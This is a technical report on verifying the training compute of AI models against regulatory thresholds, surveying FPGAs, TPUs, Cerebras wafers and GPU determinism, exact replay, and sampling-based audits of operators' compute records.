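The verifier also needs evidence that the chip actually loaded the declared bitstream. Commercial FPGAs already have hardware for authenticating their configuration, according to *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (2026). The paper describes a shift in research toward cloud services, where several customers may share the hardware and load their designs remotely. Much of this work encrypts the bitstream to prevent copying, but encryption would also prevent a verifier from reading the design without the owner's help.

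*Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (2025) proposes an attestation method for FPGAs in future mobile networks. A server first verifies the software and hardware that will carry out the attestation. The FPGA then returns an encrypted report containing a checksum and a one-time number that stops an attacker from reusing an old report. If the checksum and an accompanying signature are correct, the server releases the key that decrypts the user's bitstream, and the machine loads the bitstream. The server records every result, including failures, on a blockchain, where later changes would be hard to hide.

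This protocol would give a verifier a useful record of what the FPGA loaded and when. But the company that owns the infrastructure installs the FPGA's secret key in advance. If that company is also the operator, someone else would have to install and guard the key.

An operator could also load the declared circuit for the check and reconfigure the FPGA afterwards. Many FPGAs can even change part of their circuit while the rest keeps running. The verifier would need either repeated checks at unpredictable times or a tamper-resistant record of every change, and neither would show how much of the time the circuit was computing.

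### Could FPGAs train a reportable model?

A device that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Finishing in 90 days would take about 12,900 such devices at full speed, or 32,000 at 40% utilisation.

Current chips are in roughly this range. Knopp, Chu and Ahmad (2024), in *AMD Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 for Vision and Automotive*, estimated before production that the largest chip in that series would perform 92 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second. AMD Xilinx's *Versal AI Core Product Selection Guide* (2022) gives a higher 8-bit figure for another chip, the VC2802, and Intel's *Agilex™ 7 FPGAs and SoCs Device Overview* covers a competing family. The table includes Nvidia's H100 for comparison.

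| Device | Number format | Peak, trillion operations per second | Device-years for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Versal 2VE3858 | 16-bit floating-point | 92 | 3,400 |
| AMD Versal VC2802 | 32-bit floating-point | 17 | 18,600 |
| AMD Versal VC2802 | 8-bit integer | 202 | 1,600 |
| Intel Agilex 7 D-Series | 8-bit integer | 57 | 5,600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit floating-point | 989 | 320 |

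The AMD figures come from the AI Engines. The multiplier blocks in the VC2802's programmable logic reach 9.1 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a twentieth of the AI Engines' rate. Intel's figure comes from special multiplier blocks in the programmable logic.

Researchers rarely use FPGAs for training. *A survey on FPGA-based accelerator for ML models* (Yan, Koch and Sinnen, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that 81% were about speeding up inference and 13% about training. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to limited on-chip memory, lower peak speeds than the best GPUs, and training methods that change too quickly for hardware designers to follow. It calls it practical to use FPGAs for inference and leave training to GPUs and TPUs.

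Tian and colleagues built what they describe as the first FPGA accelerator for training transformers. Uncompressed, their largest model would take up 93.5 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, or about 23 million parameters. To fit it on the chip, they replaced each 768 × 768 weight matrix, which holds 589,824 numbers, with six small arrays that hold 4,896 in total. The whole model shrank to 1.8 megabytes and was about as accurate as the uncompressed version at interpreting requests for flight information. The parameter method would overstate its training compute if a verifier used the original 23 million parameters, because the chip never multiplies by the full matrices.

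According to the design software's reports, one pass through the training data took 482 seconds. At 40 passes, the number Tian and colleagues used for a smaller version, training would take about 5.4 hours. The design used 2,396 multiplier blocks at 100 MHz. If each block did a multiplication and an addition in every cycle, they would perform about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations over those 5.4 hours, roughly a billionth of the EU threshold.

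This is probably the largest transformer anyone has reported training on an FPGA, but it may not be the largest network. *FPDeep* (2019) trained image-recognition networks, which can have more parameters, across clusters of FPGAs. But even a run with ten thousand times as much arithmetic as Tian and colleagues' would reach only about a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

Other recent projects are smaller. *InstantFT* (2025) fine-tunes a small image-recognition network by adjusting only a few added weights. In *NeuronFabric* (2026), Ukladchikov trained a transformer with 334,000 parameters in ordinary software and plans to move the training to an FPGA. In 32-bit numbers, its weights and the two running averages for each would take up 4.0 megabytes, all of the intended device's on-chip memory. The 6.5 terabytes of data structures needed to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would fill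 about 228,000 Alveo U50 chips, eight times the number needed with Groq's first chip.

A large fleet of FPGAs could in principle make up for the slowness of each one. Fowers and colleagues wrote in 2018 that every standard server in Microsoft's design had at least one card with an FPGA or a custom chip. A hundred thousand Brainwave FPGAs running at their peak rate would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 24 days, but only in a number format Microsoft chose for running trained models. Like the Groq 3 racks, such a fleet would more likely add to a compute report by generating synthetic data than by training a model.

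## TPUs and Cerebras wafers, which train large models with partly fixed schedules

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), accelerators it designs itself. A group of TPUs with direct links between them is called a pod. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. A pod of the 2025 Ironwood generation has 9,216 chips and can perform up to 2.13 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

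The American company Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) used one to train language models. The current version has 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer and up to 1.2 petabytes outside it, enough for models of up to 24 trillion parameters, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, worth over $10 billion, is for running models. Running models can produce synthetic data, so these wafers may add to compute reports in that way as well as through training.

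TPUs and Cerebras wafers are both spatial chips, but a TPU's compiler decides more of the schedule. It fixes the order of most instructions, while a core on a Cerebras wafer starts work when data reach it.

### A 2×2 product on a systolic array

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in systolic arrays. A systolic array is a grid of multiply-accumulate units that work in lockstep and pass numbers to their neighbours in every clock cycle. The following product needs a grid of four units:

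$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix contains the data, and the right matrix contains the weights. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes a procedure in which the weights enter first, until each unit holds one, which takes two cycles here. The data then move through the grid from left to right, and the sums move down.

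| Cycle | Top left, holds 5 | Top right, holds 6 | Bottom left, holds 7 | Bottom right, holds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

In cycle 2, the 1 has moved right to the unit that holds 6. The first product, 5, has moved down to the unit that holds 7, where the 2 arrives from the left. That unit adds 2 × 7 to the 5 and completes the first entry of the result, 19.

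Each unit works in only two of the four cycles, but long inputs keep the grid busy. With 1,000 rows of data, the product would take 1,002 cycles, and every unit would work in 1,000 of them.

*Evolution, Challenges, and Optimization in Computer Architecture* (2024) points out that the running time depends on the size of the matrices, not their values. If the 6 were a 0, the top right unit would still multiply by it, and the result would be ready in the same cycle.

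### What "deterministic" meant in 2017

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) described the first TPU, which only ran trained models, in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Jonathan Ross, a co-author, later founded Groq. The chip had what the paper called a "deterministic execution model", meaning that it lacked caches, multithreading and other features that raise average speed but make response times vary. Google's services had strict limits on response time, and for one application, 99% of responses had to arrive within 7 milliseconds.

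The TPU's timing is less predictable than the exact timing of Groq's chip. The TPU's array stops if its weights or data are late and continues when they arrive, so a delay changes the running time but not the answer. For one image-recognition network, the array was active in 46% of cycles and spent about 35% waiting for weights from memory outside the chip. The chip's counters could not fully account for the other 19%.

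Google's engineers also built a performance model of the chip. Its cycle counts differed from the hardware's by 8% on average over six applications. They used the model to compare possible designs, so the 8% difference is weak evidence of how much the chip's running time varied between runs. But it suggests that predicting a TPU's running time takes more than adding up fixed delays.

Counting active cycles would overstate the useful arithmetic, as it would on Groq's chip. In the same image network, only about half of the array's units held useful weights while the array was active.

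### What the training chips leave to run time

Google has built TPUs for training since 2017. The TPU compiler, XLA, combines instructions for several units into one long instruction, which fixes their order before the program runs. It also decides which data to keep in on-chip memory, which caches do automatically on other chips. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the long instructions allow "deterministic timing".

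Their own description limits this to the work inside a core. A separate unit copies data from the large external memory and sets a flag when it finishes. The program waits for that flag before using the data, much as on Shashank's small training accelerator. If the arithmetic before that point takes 12 microseconds, a 10-microsecond copy causes no delay, but a 13-microsecond copy delays the program by one microsecond.

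Transfers between chips work in much the same way. In the newest training TPU, the TPU 8t, the system can route data around a faulty link without stopping the job, according to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. After rerouting, transfers presumably take a different amount of time.

TPUs also contain processors called SparseCores for irregular memory accesses, such as looking up scattered entries in a large table. How long a SparseCore instruction takes depends on the data. Google first used SparseCores for recommendation systems, and they now also help exchange data between chips during language model training.

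Ironwood does some arithmetic that isn't in the compiled program. To detect faulty hardware, it repeats randomly chosen vector instructions in idle slots, which adds no time. The repeated work is harmless and excludes the matrix arrays, where most of the arithmetic happens, but it shows that a chip can do extra computation that timing measurements cannot detect.

### How much the time varies in practice

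In *Using the Whole Slice*, Pazienza and El Bani (2026) timed AlphaFold2, a model that predicts protein structures, on one TPU v5e chip. Eleven runs took between 0.469 and 0.471 seconds. In a set of three repeated runs, the standard deviation was 0.12% of the average, which is about half a millisecond, or more than half a million cycles at 1 GHz. The host computer took these measurements, which include some of its own work, so the chip itself may have varied less.

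Step times are likely to vary more when training on thousands of chips, because a step ends only when the slowest chip has finished. *PRISM* (2025) found that one step in twenty took at least 12% longer than the median on a job with more than 64,000 GPUs. Jouppi and colleagues give no such figure for TPUs, but Google Cloud's *Monitor goodput with the ML Goodput Measurement library* describes a tool that records the time TPU jobs lose to variation between steps, which suggests that TPU step times vary too.

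The host computers can also affect the result. *Local Coordination for Efficient Small-Model RL on TPUs* (2026) reports a range for its step times and separates the shares of computation, network and host. In one analysis, it divides the figures for some runs by 1.13 to account for the placement of the head node, the machine that coordinates the others.

### Cores that wait for data

The second-generation Cerebras wafer has 850,000 cores, each with 48 kilobytes of memory, according to Cerebras (2023). The third has 900,000 cores. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes their layout, in which each core communicates directly only with its four neighbours. On the second generation, a data packet contains one 16-bit number and 16 bits of control information. When a packet reaches a core, the hardware looks up which instructions to run. The channel the packet arrives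 on determines the instructions, as *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (2020) explains for the first generation.

The routes across the wafer are fixed in advance, but the timing isn't. A core can have eight matrix or vector operations in progress and switch between them every cycle, depending on which have their data ready. When the wafer trains a large model, an external memory system sends the weights one layer at a time. Each weight triggers arithmetic when it arrives at a core, which then discards the weight. Any delay in this stream can therefore change when the cores work.

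A spatial chip doesn't need a static schedule. Operations have assigned places on both the Cerebras wafer and Groq's chip, but only Groq's compiler also assigns each one a clock cycle. *Let It Flow* (Lin, Cai and Surbatovich, 2026) shows that a program can give a fixed result without a fixed schedule. Its compiler produces programs whose operations start when their inputs arrive, and the paper proves that the core of the compiler preserves the result whatever order the operations run in. The compiler doesn't target Cerebras, whose own software would need a separate proof.

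### Skipping multiplications by zero

Cerebras' cores skip multiplications by zero. The sender removes zeros from the data, so they never start any work on the receiving core. Cerebras' *Harnessing the Power of Sparsity for Large GPT AI Models* confirms that zero weights need no computation during training.

If half of the weights in the earlier example are zero, the product becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&16\\15&32\end{pmatrix}$$

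The TPU's array still does eight multiplications, four of them by zero. On the wafer, the cores multiply the 5 by 1 and 3 when it arrives, then the 8 by 2 and 4. The zeros never arrive, so the cores do only four multiplications. Counting an addition with each multiplication, the TPU performs 16 operations and the wafer 8. With three non-zero weights, the wafer would perform 12. The program and matrix sizes are the same in each case, so the declared program does not determine the operation count.

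In the method that Cerebras described in 2023, zeros in the stored data don't reduce the work, because each arriving weight multiplies all of the data. If half of the data were zero instead of half of the weights, the wafer would still do all eight multiplications. According to slides from Cerebras (2020), some functions between a network's layers turn many intermediate results into zeros, which the sender can also remove. The number of multiplications then depends on the training data.

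Electronic Design's *Cerebras Systems Unveils the Industry's First Trillion Transistor Chip* reports that the share of zeros in deep learning is 50 to 98 percent in many cases. An ordinary count would then be 2 to 50 times the number of operations executed. Those multiples are probably far too high for standard language model training, because weights that training can adjust freely are almost never exactly zero. To save much computation, the developer would normally have to set many weights to zero on purpose.

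According to *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026), Cerebras' interface for the programming library PyTorch stores a sparse matrix in full, together with a mask that marks the zeros. If the mask stays the same throughout training, a verifier can count the non-zero weights from it once. If 300 billion of a model's 400 billion weights are zero, the parameter method should then use 100 billion, just as it uses only the active parameters of a mixture of experts. If the mask changes during training, the verifier needs every version of it.

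### What a verifier could read from the compiled programs

Google already derives operation counts from the programs it runs on its TPUs. According to *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), Google estimates the number of operations from the sizes in a program's computation graph, calculates how long they would take at peak speed, and divides that time by the actual running time. The result is close to the measure called utilisation in compute reports.

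Google uses the graph from before XLA optimises it, because the compiler can recompute some results instead of storing them. This unoptimised graph is more useful for an EU report, since the EU figure excludes recomputation. The graph would still include any recomputation that the engineers wrote into the program, and the verifier would have to subtract it.

The optimised program shows which instructions the chip will execute and where it may have to wait, so it gives the order of the work and a minimum running time. A verifier also needs the number of times each loop runs. AlphaFold2's public code, for instance, has a loop that feeds the model's output back into it, and the user can choose how many times it runs.

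Getting trustworthy copies of these programs may be harder than reading them. Google designs the chips, writes the compiler and trains the models, so a regulator checking Gemini could not compare Google's account with one from an independent chip supplier.

A compiled program for the Cerebras wafer should show the matrix sizes, the routes and the code that each channel starts. A verifier could use these to calculate the number of operations if no value is zero, which is an upper limit. The number executed also depends on the mask or the data, and the program doesn't determine the order in which operations run or the exact running time.

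A simulation could help with the timing, but outsiders have limited information about the hardware. *Near-Optimal Wafer-Scale Reduce* (2024) used a simulator to measure one small delay and got 2 cycles, while other researchers had reported about 7. The simulator models ideal conditions. *DABench-LLM* (2026) tested the older CS-2 system because chip-level data for its successor were not public.

### Which peak rate belongs in the report

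Both chips fit the EU's hardware method, but manufacturers tend to advertise the highest peak performance they can justify. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the TPU 8t's peak in a 4-bit format, and Cerebras gives its wafers' peaks for sparse arithmetic, counting multiplications that the chip skips.

| Chip | Advertised peak, trillion operations per second | 16-bit peak without skipping zeros |
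|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | 12,600 (4-bit) | about 3,150, if each halving of the format doubles the rate |
| Ironwood TPU | 4,614 (8-bit) | 2,307 |
| Cerebras WSE-2 | 75,000 (sparse 16-bit) | 7,500 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 125,000 (sparse 16-bit) | not disclosed |

The WSE-2's lower figure is easy to check. Each core has four multiply-accumulate units, which together perform eight operations per cycle, so 850,000 cores at 1.1 GHz perform 850,000 × 8 × 1.1 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The sparse figure is ten times higher, which would result from assuming that nine out of ten values are zero and counting the skipped multiplications as work.

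An inflated peak still gives the correct total if utilisation is measured against the same peak. A WSE-2 that executes 3,000 trillion operations per second runs at 40% of its dense peak or 4% of its sparse one, and both give the same total. The total is wrong if a verifier multiplies one peak by a utilisation measured against the other. For example, a verifier who assumes that a hundred WSE-3 systems ran for 30 days at 40% of their advertised sparse peak would calculate 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold. If the 40% referred to the dense peak, and the WSE-3's dense peak is also a tenth of its sparse one, the systems performed only 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

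With TPUs, the number format can cause a similar mistake. Vahdat gives the peak of a TPU 8t pod as 121 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, without naming a format, and describes it as nearly three times that of the previous generation, Ironwood. The figure matches 9,600 chips at the 4-bit rate, but the comparison is correct only against Ironwood's 8-bit peak. If the 4-bit format doubles the 8-bit rate, the new pod would be about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood with both at 8 bits. President Biden's revoked order set a cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, which one TPU 8t pod would have exceeded in 4-bit arithmetic but not in 8-bit.

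The TPU v5p has the same peak rate for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, so using fewer bits doesn't always raise the rate. *TensorFlow as a DSL for stencil-based computation* (2022) reports that a core on the first Cerebras wafer could do four 16-bit operations per cycle but only one 32-bit operation. The wafer's total peak also depended on the clock, the power settings and how many cores were configured. *Near-Optimal Wafer-Scale Reduce* gives the second-generation wafer around 750,000 cores, 100,000 fewer than Cerebras states, which would lower the peak by 12%. A compute report should therefore state the number format, the count of working cores and the clock speed along with the peak.

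The utilisation figure has to cover the same chips and period as the rest of the calculation. When Pazienza and El Bani ran AlphaFold2 on a group of eight TPU chips, it used only one of them by default. Combining a cloud bill for all eight chips with the utilisation of the one in use would overstate the compute eightfold.

Failures can cause a smaller error of the same kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day training run on GPUs in which 77.0% of the time went into steps that remained part of the final training. If a provider measured utilisation during those steps alone and multiplied it by the full 21.9 days, it would overstate the arithmetic done in those steps by 30%. Jouppi and colleagues give a comparable share of 93% for Gemini 2.5, which would make the overstatement about 8%.

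## GPUs, where time varies but results can be reproduced

A verifier cannot predict a GPU's running time to the clock cycle, but can run part of a declared job again and compare the results. The comparison is simplest if repeating an honestly declared computation gives exactly the same bits. Most small differences between GPU runs have specific causes that an operator can record or remove, although engineers have often treated these differences as unavoidable noise.

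### Why the running time varies

A GPU runs threads (separate strands of a program) in groups of 32 called warps. Each of the chip's processors holds many warps, and in every clock cycle a scheduler chooses among those whose data have arrived. A short delay in one memory read can therefore change which warp runs next and the timing of the work that follows.

The clock speed changes too, for example when the chip gets hot and slows down. Nvidia's own measuring tool clears the caches and adjusts the clock to get repeatable timings (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). An operator would have little reason to do that during training, because clearing the caches slows a program.

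### Why the results can vary too

Because chips round after each floating-point addition, the order of the additions can change the sum. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show this with three numbers in a 16-bit format:

$$(65504 + (-65504)) + 1 = 1$$

$$65504 + ((-65504) + 1) = 0$$

In the second line, the inner sum should be −65,503. At this size the format can represent only multiples of 32, so the chip rounds the sum back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

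Most GPU programs fix the order of their additions in advance. Each group of threads adds up its share of the numbers, and the program then combines the partial sums in a set order, so the result is the same even if the groups finish at different times.

Atomic addition is the main exception. This instruction lets many threads add to the same place in memory without overwriting one another, and the additions happen in whatever order the threads arrive. That order depends on the scheduler, the caches and the clock, so variations in the chip's timing can change the result.

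Results also differ between chip designs. Badash and colleagues found that the matrix units in Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, add 16 products in two stages, while those in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, add all 16 at once. The same program can therefore produce slightly different results on an A100 and an H100, even if each chip produces the same result every time.

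### A thousand runs with a thousand results

In a 2024 experiment reported in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, researchers trained a small network to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects, using the citations between them. They fixed every source of variation except one atomic operation, which adds up information from neighbouring papers in no set order. After 1,000 training runs of ten passes through the data, every run had produced a different set of weights. The models fitted the data about equally well, so comparing their quality would not have revealed the differences.

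With a deterministic version of the operation, the results repeated exactly, but training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18. Most of the slowdown probably came from that operation, which took 161 microseconds on an H100 in its deterministic version and 12.8 in its ordinary one (Groq's chip took 12.0). Making plain sums deterministic slowed them much less. The best deterministic method was 0.2% slower than the atomic one on one Nvidia GPU and 4.5% slower on another.

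### Reproducing a model's answers bit for bit

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested whether ordinary inference on GPUs gives exactly the same results when repeated. The tests used two common programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented Nvidia GPUs. Cankaya did not modify either program or turn on any determinism settings. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens and, in some tests, the intermediate results inside the network.

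The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in number formats from 4 to 16 bits. Repeated runs were identical to the last bit when they used the same hardware model, software versions, number format for the weights, split of work across GPUs, and batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together).

In one test, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters processed the same prompt ten times on each of seven GPU products. Each product gave identical results every time. Results from two versions of the A100 also matched each other, as did those from two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. The A40's results differed from the A100's, although both GPUs belong to the Ampere generation, so recording only the generation would not be enough for an exact replay.

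| What Cankaya changed | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or another card of the same model | None |
| A100 to H100 | Different |
| CUDA (Nvidia's GPU software) 11.8 to 12.1, on an A100 | Internal values differed by 1–5% |
| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9, on an A100 | None |
| Whole layers spread over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | None |
| Number of requests in the batch | Usually different, but no effect when processing prompts above about 4,000 tokens |
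| Content of the other requests in the batch | None |

The batch size matters because it influences which kernel (a routine that runs on the GPU) the software selects. *Detent* (2026) explains that the kernel determines how the chip groups a request's additions. The software might split a long sum into several parts to keep the whole chip busy when the batch has few requests, but leave the same sum unsplit when it has many.

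The exceptions all involved atomic additions. One Qwen model, compressed to a small integer format, gave identical results with one kernel and varying results with another. The second kernel's source code contains the atomic instruction. Cankaya traced the variation in Kimi-K2-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model, to the same step, in which the chip converts compressed weights back into ordinary numbers.

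An operator who avoids these kernels can make inference reproducible by keeping the weights and a record of the setup. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per pass through the model. If a server processes new prompts in the same pass as answers already in progress, the record must also include the length of each prompt and answer, and identify which are prompts and which are answers.

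### Predicting a GPU's results on an ordinary processor

The verifier may not have the operator's type of GPU, or may not trust one. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of the GPU. For some functions, it uses a table of the GPU's real outputs, and the table for exponentials alone is 4 gigabytes. The emulator also needs a catalogue of which kernel Nvidia's software selects for each matrix size, because Cankaya found no obvious rule behind the choices.

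The test model was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters. The emulator predicted every bit correctly for the model's feed-forward blocks, where much of the arithmetic happens, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100, it also matched all 71 million values compared for an attention block, as well as a complete pass through the model's 36 layers. The only remaining errors were on the H100, where Nvidia's software sometimes selects an undocumented kernel for short prompts. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the emulator got 37.9% of the values in one matrix product wrong.

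Exact prediction is useful because an approximate comparison misses some changes. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, changing the compression format of the weights produced differences about 27 times as large as those caused by the change of chip. But a change in batch size was undetectable because it caused differences no larger than the normal ones between the two chips.

The evidence covers only inference on Nvidia hardware. Mixture-of-experts models gave repeatable results on GPUs, but the emulator does not yet handle them. For a compute report, replaying inference could help check the computation used to generate private synthetic data. Training is harder to replay because the backward pass often uses atomic additions.

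### Replaying training on a different GPU

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes an earlier way to replay training exactly on a different type of GPU. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between the chips' results begin in the last digits, so the rounding usually removes them.

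Rounding alone fails when two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, the trainer's GPU might give 2.4999, which rounds to 2, while the auditor's gives 2.5001, which rounds to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "down", and the auditor also rounds down to 2.

The trainer records a rounding direction only for results far enough from the rounded value, and the auditor rounds the others normally. Copying every direction would create new errors. If the trainer rounds 1.9999 up to 2 and the auditor gets 2.0001, copying the trainer's direction would make the auditor round up to 3.

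Srivastava and colleagues tested this by training an image-recognition network with 23 million parameters and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly for both models and every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

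The trainer also publishes a commitment to the weights at regular intervals. If the final weights differ, the two sides compare the commitments from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half that contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,024 saved points, ten comparisons locate the interval in which the runs first differed. A judge then needs to repeat only that interval to decide who is right.

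The method would require a lot of storage and computation for a model near a legal threshold. For GPT-2, the compressed record of rounding directions took about 18 megabytes per training step of 512 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. At the same rate, the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 405B would need about 550 petabytes, and a larger model has more results to record for each token. The auditor used at most about 25 of the recorded directions per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones. The method also requires 64-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do slowly, and Srivastava and colleagues left training across several GPUs to future work.

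*Hawkeye*, by Badash and colleagues including Srivastava and Boneh, needs no rounding record because it simulates the GPU's matrix arithmetic on a CPU. Its results matched those of three generations of Nvidia GPU on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices for each combination tested, and on products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. It does not yet cover attention or a complete training run.

### Bitwise comparison at ByteDance

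ByteDance already compares large training runs bit for bit to find software errors. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which runs on jobs of up to 512 chips. The system records a short fingerprint of each operation's inputs and outputs, then finds the first operation where two runs differ.

The two runs can be meaningfully compared only if they use the same random numbers, the same data in the same order, and the same kernels, and add partial results from different chips in the same order. ByteDance's engineers fix all of this but do not control thread timing. If a change in thread timing alters the result, they treat it as a possible bug.

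In one case, a training run on a thousand GPUs began to behave oddly after about 3,000 steps because two threads were writing to the same place in memory and corrupting a few numbers. At the first affected step, the model's average error differed from a correct run's by only 0.00001. Engineers searched for the cause for five days. When the fault appeared again in a later run, they used OpGuard to find it in about 15 minutes.

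By mid-2026 the system had helped diagnose 20 faults in production. Zhou and colleagues then tested it without controlling the sources of variation, accepting small numerical differences instead. The system found the exact starting point of 10 of the 20 faults with a tolerance of 0.00001, and 7 with a tolerance of 0.001.

Checking everything made training take 1.8 to 1.95 times as long. With the usual debugging mode, which skips some trusted operations, training took 1.25 to 1.45 times as long. A lighter mode, which checks only communication between chips, added about 1% to training time and can run throughout a production job.

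These results are strong evidence that exact comparison works on real training software, but Zhou and colleagues had no reason to guard against a dishonest operator. Their fingerprint combines numbers with XOR, a simple logical operation, so someone could easily construct different data with the same fingerprint. A verifier would need a cryptographic fingerprint.

The light mode also found 21 machines that sometimes calculated wrong values without reporting an error, though all had passed the manufacturers' health checks. An honest operator with such a machine could fail a replay, because healthy hardware would produce a different result. The verifier would therefore need to investigate a mismatch before treating it as cheating, and a dishonest operator could falsely blame faulty hardware.

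### Whether a whole fleet can stay reproducible

A common objection to exact replay is that it depends on too much software. A training job uses mathematical libraries, communication software, compilers, custom kernels and a data pipeline, and one non-deterministic part can prevent an exact match. Some operations have no deterministic version. The 2024 researchers got an error when they requested a deterministic version of one operation in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and warned that the library's documentation may be incomplete.

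Zhou and colleagues share part of this concern, calling exact reproducibility across a fleet of different GPUs, drivers and libraries fragile because one upgrade can break it. They cite PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, as a rare case in which engineers controlled the whole system closely enough to get identical results after restarting from any saved point. *OVIG* also calls exact replay difficult to deploy in optimised training, and determines by experiment how much difference in the gradients to tolerate.

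A verifier only needs each job to give the same results when it is repeated under its recorded conditions. The results don't have to match across a whole fleet or between software versions. The operator can store the exact software with the job, and the verifier can replay it on the same GPU model, so an upgrade doesn't affect the record of earlier jobs. ByteDance's experience suggests that even these conditions can vary somewhat, because its engineers matched runs whose software was several revisions apart, and some from different training systems.

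The harder part of the objection is the cost to honest operators. If determinism slowed all training severely, companies would resist it or move work to unmonitored chips. Recent measurements vary widely:

| Work | Cost of reproducible results |
|---|---|
| Small graph network, 2024 | 2.7 times the training time |
| Attention in the backward pass, FlashAttention-3 and -4 | 24% and 19% more time |
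| Training step of a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a newer attention kernel | Within 0.5% of the ordinary speed |
| Inference, when one request forces its whole batch to use batch-invariant kernels | 56% lower throughput |

The figures for attention come from *FoldAttention* (2026), which introduced the newer kernel. The inference figure comes from *LLM-42* (2026) and concerns batch invariance, a stricter property under which a request's result doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch. Exact replay doesn't require batch invariance if the operator records the batch size.

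Developers also have their own reasons to want determinism. The Chinese company DeepSeek built deterministic kernels for training and inference, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "minimal performance overhead". The company uses these kernels to trace hardware and software faults and to investigate sudden jumps in a model's error. The objection therefore seems much weaker for companies that write their own kernels. It remains serious for smaller developers who depend on other people's software, and for new kinds of model whose operations nobody has yet made deterministic.

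Accepting small differences would avoid some of this work, but a dishonest operator could hide changes within the tolerance. *DASH* (2026) measured how large the tolerance might have to be. Over ten runs of the same backward pass, the largest differences in the gradients averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005 with non-deterministic attention kernels, and were zero with deterministic ones.

### Checking a random sample

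Replaying a whole training run would cost about as much as the original, so a verifier would check randomly chosen parts. If a fraction f of the recorded steps is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. If the verifier makes n independent checks, the probability of finding at least one false step is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. The size of the record hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks are about as informative for a billion steps as for a million.

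| Share of steps that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The operator has to commit to the whole record before learning which steps the verifier will choose. Otherwise it could prepare honest results for those steps alone.

Sampling takes especially little computation for inference, because the verifier can replay each answer separately. Cankaya considers a model with 100 billion active parameters and a sample of 3,200 requests, each about 6,000 tokens long including the answer. Replaying the sample takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations and gives a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of requests. Based on the operation count alone, three server processors could do this in a day. Cankaya expects the emulator to need at least ten times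 as many processors, which would still be a small installation.

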